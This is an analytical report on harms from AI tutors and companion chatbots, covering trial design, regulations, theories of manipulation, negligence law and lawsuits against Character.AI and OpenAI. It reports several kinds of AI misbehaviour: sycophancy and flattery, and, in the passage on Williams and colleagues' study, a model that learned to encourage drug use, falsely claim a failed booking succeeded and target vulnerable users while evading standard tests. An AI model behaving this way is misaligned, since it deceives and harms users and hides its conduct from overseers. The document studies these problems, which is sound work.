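Good replies still don't guarantee that pupils learn, so a certifier also needs their unassisted performance, from a trial large enough to detect a modest loss. If a trial randomly assigns n pupils to each group, the margin of error on the effect, in standard deviations, is roughly:

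margin = 1.96 × √(2 ÷ n)

The margin is 0.28 with 100 pupils in each group, so a loss like the one in the Turkish trial could go undetected. With 800, it is 0.10, which would be narrow enough to rule out all but a small loss. A trial that assigns whole classes needs several times as many pupils, because classmates tend to be alike. A small company can't afford that, but a government that certifies tutors could arrange it by choosing at random which schools get a new product first.

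The same schools could test pupils again a year or two later to see whether a gain has faded or a small loss has grown. The product will have changed by then, so the company should keep a record of each version and when pupils used it. Follow-ups for companions should include ratings by classmates.

Variety needs its own measure, and none of the English standards asks for one. A tester could send a tutor the same essay question as 100 different pupils, sort the theses it suggests by what they argue, and calculate:

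effective number of theses = 1 ÷ (sum of each thesis's share, squared)

If four theses come up equally often, the answer is 4. If one comes up 85 times and the other three 5 times each, the answer is 1 ÷ (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²), or about 1.4, although a simple count would still give 4. The tester should compare this number with the result for what pupils write when they plan alone, since they may not be very original either. For a question with one right answer, the number should be close to 1.

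### Which harms the rules cover

| Instrument | Force and scope | Harms it covers | Harms it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | Non-statutory; AI products for schools and colleges | Over-reliance, emotional dependence, distress, flattery and other manipulation | Homogenisation; one-sided information without flattery; chatbots that pupils use at home |
| Article 29 of the UN Convention | Binds governments that have ratified it; the education of children | Setbacks to a child's abilities, personality or respect for other cultures | Harm to adults; specific duties for companies |
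| UNICEF's guidance | Not binding; governments and companies whose AI affects children | Threats to safety, privacy, fairness, development and well-being | Harm to adults; homogenisation is not among its ten requirements |
| California's SB 243 | Law; companion chatbots | Mistaking AI for a person, suicide and self-harm, sexual content for known minors, very long sessions | Sycophancy, over-reliance in learning, homogenisation, loss of social skills |
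| China's draft of December 2025 | Proposed rules; AI that imitates people | Emotional dependence, replacement of social relationships, obstructed exits, crises | Over-reliance in schoolwork, homogenisation |

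## Can there be such harm without intent?

A chatbot can damage someone's judgement or development without anybody wanting it to, though motives matter when deciding whom to blame. England's standards and California's law set out what companies' products should do, whatever the companies intend. Much of the public argument about AI is instead about motives, with critics accusing companies of making chatbots addictive on purpose and companies replying that they want to help people.

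### The argument

The case for this is short:

1. A person suffers an epistemic or developmental harm if her beliefs or abilities end up worse than in the relevant baseline.
2. An AI tutor or companion can leave her worse off in this way although nobody aims at it.
3. So such a harm doesn't require intent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise doesn't depend on which baseline is right, because none of the rival accounts of harm refers to anyone's state of mind. Even if harm in the legal sense includes a violation of rights, people can violate rights by accident, as careless drivers do.

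There is direct evidence for the second premise. The researchers in the Turkish school trial weren't trying to make anyone worse at maths, but the students with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse in the exam. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot made players surer of wrong guesses, though it hadn't been instructed to agree with them. Chandra and colleagues point out that the simulated chatbot that led ideal reasoners into false certainty had no goal of convincing them of anything.

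Developers choose how a tutor responds, but they can choose a design without intending all its effects, just as an architect who puts a glass wall on a building doesn't intend birds to fly into it. Knox and colleagues trace the harmful traits of AI companions to causes such as training data that expresses the trait, short design cycles and a lack of established norms, none of which requires ill will. They also mention commercial incentives and systems optimised for engagement, where motives are more open to question.

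### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Blame does depend on what people were thinking. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. The invented examples here concern a tutor that gives pupils answers too readily.

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | A company hopes that pupils will never manage without its tutor, so it removes the hints |
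| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result, without necessarily wanting it | The company's own trial shows that pupils learn less, and it releases the tutor because answers sell better than hints |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A staff researcher warns that pupils may learn less, and managers cancel the trial that would have checked |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when a careful person would have | Nobody thinks of testing pupils without the tutor, although published trials have found losses |

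A pupil could get the same exam mark in all four cases. She could also get that mark after using a tutor from a company that tested it properly but missed a rare effect, in which case the company would have harmed her without being at fault.

Punishment usually requires more than a failure to take care. Under the Code, when a criminal law doesn't specify a state of mind, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. A company that was merely negligent is more likely to have to pay compensation than to be punished.

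These categories are harder to apply to a product with millions of users. Suppose a tutor has a 1% chance of setting back any given pupil. A company with a million users can expect to set back about 10,000 of them. It takes a small risk with each pupil but is practically certain to harm somebody. That near-certainty may not be enough to say that the company knowingly harms pupils. Every large carmaker knows that people will die in its cars, but few would say that it knowingly kills them. The company should be judged by whether it had a good reason to accept the risk and did what it reasonably could to reduce it.

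### Is an agreeable chatbot manipulative?

Manipulation may require intent even if harm doesn't. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is covert if the people affected aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options.

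On this definition, an agreeable chatbot that nobody designed to be agreeable doesn't manipulate anyone, unless the chatbot itself can have intentions. Participants in the *Science* experiments called such chatbots "objective", so the influence may well be hidden, but manipulation also requires intent.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden either. He borrows Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, whose father doesn't want her to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. She may understand exactly what he is doing, but it still seems manipulative. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim noticed it. People might then blame victims for failing to notice, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining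 the manipulators.

Susser and colleagues reply that a ploy the victim sees through is an attempt at manipulation that failed. This fits the case of a salesman whose flattery makes a customer laugh and leave, but it is less convincing for Janice, because the ploy worked on her.

Klenk proposes that a manipulator meets two conditions:

- He aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
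- He doesn't care whether that method shows her any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he renamed it indifference, because manipulators often plan very carefully. He also broadened the first condition so that a design's function can take the place of a person's aim. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers, even if no designer intended this. A video site's recommendations may have the function of keeping people watching, and the system selects videos without regard to whether anyone has good reason to watch them.

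The two definitions give different verdicts on some invented cases.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|
| A company secretly trains a companion to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| A user recognises the guilt trip for what it is, but stays | A failed attempt | Manipulation |
| A tutor agrees with pupils' opinions because training rewarded approval, which nobody had planned | Not manipulation, because nobody intended it | Manipulation, if winning approval explains the agreement |
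| A pupil asks for the answer to a sum and the tutor gives it | Not manipulation | Unclear, because the tutor affects what she believes without showing her why |

The last case is a problem for Klenk's account because few people would call an honest answer manipulative. He accepts that his definition covers some harmless influence, such as parents getting a small child to do something she is too young to understand, and thinks this is often permissible. He also acknowledges that the account must avoid classifying too much generative AI as manipulative; a label that applied to nearly every chatbot would do little to identify the bad ones.

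The case also shows that testing only for manipulation would miss some harms. A pupil can come to rely too much on a tutor that does exactly what she asks, and three years of its honest answers may harm her more than a single attempt to make her feel guilty.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on one definition. They describe four factors that a definition could include, each of which researchers would study differently:

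- *Incentives*: whether influencing people in a certain way increases the reward a system receives in training. Developers can look for these in the training set-up.
- *Intent*: whether the system acts on those incentives reliably, as part of something like a plan.
- *Covertness*: how far people are unaware of what the system is doing to them. Asking them is an imperfect test, because the question may itself put the idea in their heads.
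- *Harm*: whether people end up worse off than in a suitable baseline.

A system can have an incentive without acting on it, and covert influence can benefit people. Separating these factors seems more useful for preventing harm than arguing about the word, because each factor suggests a remedy. If the incentive is the problem, for instance, the company can change what it rewards.

### Can a model itself intend something?

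Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. They also describe a stricter definition by Henry Ashton, inspired by criminal law, on which a system intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe whether the result occurs;
- it foresees that its action will cause the result; and
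- the result benefits it.

An AI tutor that gives a pupil every answer probably doesn't intend to make her worse at maths. It usually can't observe how she does without its help, and it gains nothing if her ability falls. It could more plausibly intend to win her approval.

Training a chatbot on user approval can teach it to encourage harmful behavior and to deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model from Meta on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book travel, the booking tool failed, and users gave low ratings if it admitted this. The model behaved well in nearly all cases at first, but within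 a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use in the first setting and pretended that the booking had succeeded in the second.

The researchers then made only some users easy to exploit, with background information suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Using another AI model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler kinds of manipulation instead.

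In one experiment, a model learned to target vulnerable people because the ratings rewarded it, though nobody had told it to. The users were other language models, and the researchers had set up their ratings so that harmful replies would score well. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in products with real users.

It is harder to say whether the model intended to manipulate. Its tactics changed with the user in ways that earned approval, which fits Carroll and colleagues' definition fairly well. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning, some passages were consistent with deliberate strategy, but more often the reasoning was an argument that the harmful reply was good for the user. There is some evidence that the model sought approval, but much less that it sought to cause harm.

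Even clear evidence of intent wouldn't make it appropriate to blame the model. A cat stalking a bird seems to have a plan, but people don't hold it morally responsible. Carroll and colleagues emphasise that describing a system as having intent doesn't absolve the people who designed it.

### Users' preferences or developers' choices?

Newer work suggests that models are sycophantic only partly because users' ratings reward flattery. If that were the whole explanation, developers could say that they were only giving users what they want. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. It measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

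Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on people's preferences. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the opinion test, for instance, Tülu 3 agreed with users 72% of the time after learning only to predict text, 85% after fine-tuning on examples, and 92% after preference training.

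This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on what raters prefer. It is harder to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that models trained only to predict text rarely drop an answer when a user objects. In Yang and colleagues' tests, such models often did. Different methods may explain the disagreement, so it is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from this first stage of training.

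Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. That makes developers more responsible for sycophancy, but it isn't evidence that they wanted it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that makes OLMo and Tülu, doesn't depend on chatbot subscriptions, and its models are sycophantic too. A company could therefore produce a sycophantic chatbot by choosing training examples carelessly. The results may not apply to much larger commercial models, though, and GPT-4o's sycophancy problem in 2025 did involve users' ratings.

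### When a company knows and carries on

A company can't easily excuse harm as carelessness once it knows what its product does. Suppose a tutoring company learns from its own trial that pupils who get instant answers do worse in exams, but keeps the instant answers because pupils who have them use the tutor for longer. This company no longer seems innocent. Before the trial it was negligent at most, but now it knows about the harm.

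One test of whether the company now harms pupils on purpose is whether it would welcome a redesign that removed the damage but kept pupils using the tutor just as much. If it would, the damage is a side effect that the company accepts. If it wouldn't, because pupils' inability to work alone is what keeps them paying, the damage has become part of how the company makes money. Even if nobody at the company bears pupils any ill will, that is much closer to harming them on purpose.

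A company's state of mind can change within days, as OpenAI's did after it released a flattering version of GPT-4o. Expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. Whether releasing it anyway was negligent or reckless depends on how clearly they had warned of harm, and "slightly off" is a weak warning. Once OpenAI had seen how the model treated users, keeping it in use would have been much worse, and the company began withdrawing it.

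Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Showing that a particular company kept a harmful design for this reason requires evidence of what its staff knew and why they made that decision.

A company could reply that people choose to use its product. This reply is strong when the user is an adult who knows what she is giving up, such as a shopkeeper who would rather have a chatbot write her letters. It is weaker when users can't see the effect. A woman who thinks her chatbot is objective hasn't agreed to be flattered, and a ten-year-old can't agree to finish school without being able to write.

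Another reply is that benefits can justify effects that a company foresees but doesn't want. Doctors knowingly prescribe drugs with side effects, and Susser and colleagues accept that a greater benefit may justify even manipulation. So a company isn't guilty just because it foresaw the harm. But a benefit can justify the harm only if it depends on the design that causes it. Suppose office workers value instant answers, while pupils learn less from them. The workers' convenience doesn't justify the pupils' loss if the company could easily switch school accounts to hints. If it keeps instant answers in those accounts only to increase use, the company benefits most while the pupils learn less.

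### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulative AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only if every step in a chain is present:

1. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. It does so "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
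3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that regulators don't have to prove that anyone wanted to distort her behaviour. The Act's introductory recitals add that a company need not have intended the significant harm. So the Act is consistent with the argument from premises on harm itself.

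The word "purposefully" still causes difficulty because it seems to make intent a requirement again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written when the Act was still a draft, suggests using incentives, intent and covertness to decide which techniques are purposeful. The intent can be the system's own, in the sense of planning towards an objective. On that reading, the ban might cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, even though no person had planned its tactics. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation doesn't use the word "purposefully", so it might be easier to apply to a companion that exploits a child's inexperience.

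The requirement of significant harm is the bigger obstacle for slow effects. The recitals describe such harm as important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and say it can build up over time. But Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm that can come from months of conversation with a chatbot. Suppose a depressed man tells a companion every night that his life is hopeless, and it keeps agreeing. Each reply may seem insignificant, and it would be hard to identify a particular decision that the companion distorted. Krook also doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI will solve this, since they can get attached anyway.

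An AI tutor that weakens a pupil's writing would probably fall outside the ban. It may use no manipulative technique, and a regulator would have to argue that poor essay writing is a significant harm.

### Negligence, defects and unfairness in American law

American law offers several routes to liability that don't require intent. In a *negligence* case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

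B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company could add hints to its tutor for $200,000. Without them, 10% of its 50,000 pupils will each need extra lessons costing $60. The expected loss is 0.1 × 50,000 × $60, or $300,000, which is more than the hints would cost, so leaving them out is negligent by this test. Courts seldom calculate this literally, and losses such as a child's willingness to persist are hard to price.

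A *defective design* case is about what is wrong with the product, not how carefully the company behaved. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test is similar to Knox and colleagues' comparison with a more responsibly designed companion. If another company already sells a tutor that gives hints first, the injured person can easily point to it as the alternative. But they usually must first persuade the court that software that produces words is a product.

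State and federal consumer laws also ban deceptive and *unfair* practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The last two conditions address two replies a company might also make in a moral argument: that users chose the product and that it does more good than harm. Intent may still affect the penalty. Florida imposes civil penalties for wilful violations, but a violation also counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

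### The case against Character.AI

The best-known lawsuit to test these ideas ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. She claimed, among other things, that the company had been negligent and that the app was defective.

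In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed the negligence and design claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

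In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The terms are not public. No jury decided whether the app's design had caused the death, and other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling. Kentucky has since sued Character Technologies, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

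### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Most of the alleged harms are physical or could become so, such as encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, and dangerous medical advice. The states also allege damage to critical thinking, and they present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

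Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also reports that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards, in August.

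The Florida Attorney General's complaint (2026) attributes several states of mind to OpenAI. It calls the company's introduction of ChatGPT "careless", its lack of safeguards for minors "reckless", and its use of human-like language to prolong conversations "purposeful". Lawyers often plead alternatives like these so that a case can survive if they prove only the least serious. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* presents the product liability argument as the most important, because treating ChatGPT as a product would expose the company to liability well beyond this case.

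Florida's complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to draw users into longer conversations. That purpose looks difficult to prove from the design alone, because researchers had found language models echoing users' views by 2022, and Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in a non-profit's models. OpenAI could still have noticed the tendency and kept it for profit. Internal messages would be much better evidence of that than the chatbot's behaviour.

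The evidence on lost skills is also weaker than the complaint suggests. The complaint cites an MIT study in which people who used ChatGPT to write essays showed less brain connectivity and mostly couldn't quote from what they had just written. That is to be expected when somebody else writes an essay, and it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to write one. A survey by Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft relied on workers' own reports of their effort. The complaint also relies on the four-week chatbot experiment's link between heavy use and loneliness, which self-selection could explain. The randomised trials in which people did worse on tests after getting ready-made answers would better support the claim about lost skills.

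### Why a lost skill is harder to prove than an injury

An injury usually has a date, and investigators can compare the medical record with the conversation that came before it. Even then they may disagree about the cause, as they did in Garcia's case. When someone gradually loses a skill, or never acquires it, there is often no date, no record of how good she was before, and no single reply to examine. She may also have used several chatbots and had a bad teacher, which makes the cause harder to identify.

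Statistics can show that a tutor harmed some pupils without showing which ones. Suppose 10% of pupils fall behind in writing without a certain tutor and 14% do with it, and the tutor keeps nobody from falling behind. Among 100,000 users, it causes 4,000 of the 14,000 cases of falling behind. Each of those 14,000 pupils can therefore show only a 29% chance that the tutor was the cause, but an ordinary civil case requires showing that it was more likely than not. Any pupil without other evidence, such as logs in which the tutor wrote all her essays, would lose. The tutor would have to more than double the rate of falling behind for statistics alone to be enough.

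American courts have also been reluctant to treat poor education as an injury. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man had finished high school reading at only about the level of a ten-year-old. A California appeal court rejected his negligence claim, partly because there was no agreed standard of good teaching and partly because many things outside school affect whether a child learns to read. A company that sells a tutor is in a weaker position than a public school if it has promised results, but it could also argue that many things besides its product affect how well a child learns.

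This helps explain why states rely on consumer law. To show deception, a state can compare what a company told parents with what was true, without proving that a particular child lost a skill. To show unfairness, it can add up small losses across many users, but it still needs good evidence that the losses occurred. Klenk and Hancock (2019) similarly argue that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Ambrose criticises proposed chatbot laws for "nebulous" definitions of harm, and the term "cognitive decline" is also vague until someone specifies a test for it.

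The company is often in the best position to run that test, but the law may discourage it from doing so. If it finds that pupils are learning less, it can no longer claim ignorance, but if it never tests, the worst that anyone can easily prove is negligence. A legal duty to measure pupils' unassisted performance would remove the advantage of not testing, because failing to test would itself break the law.
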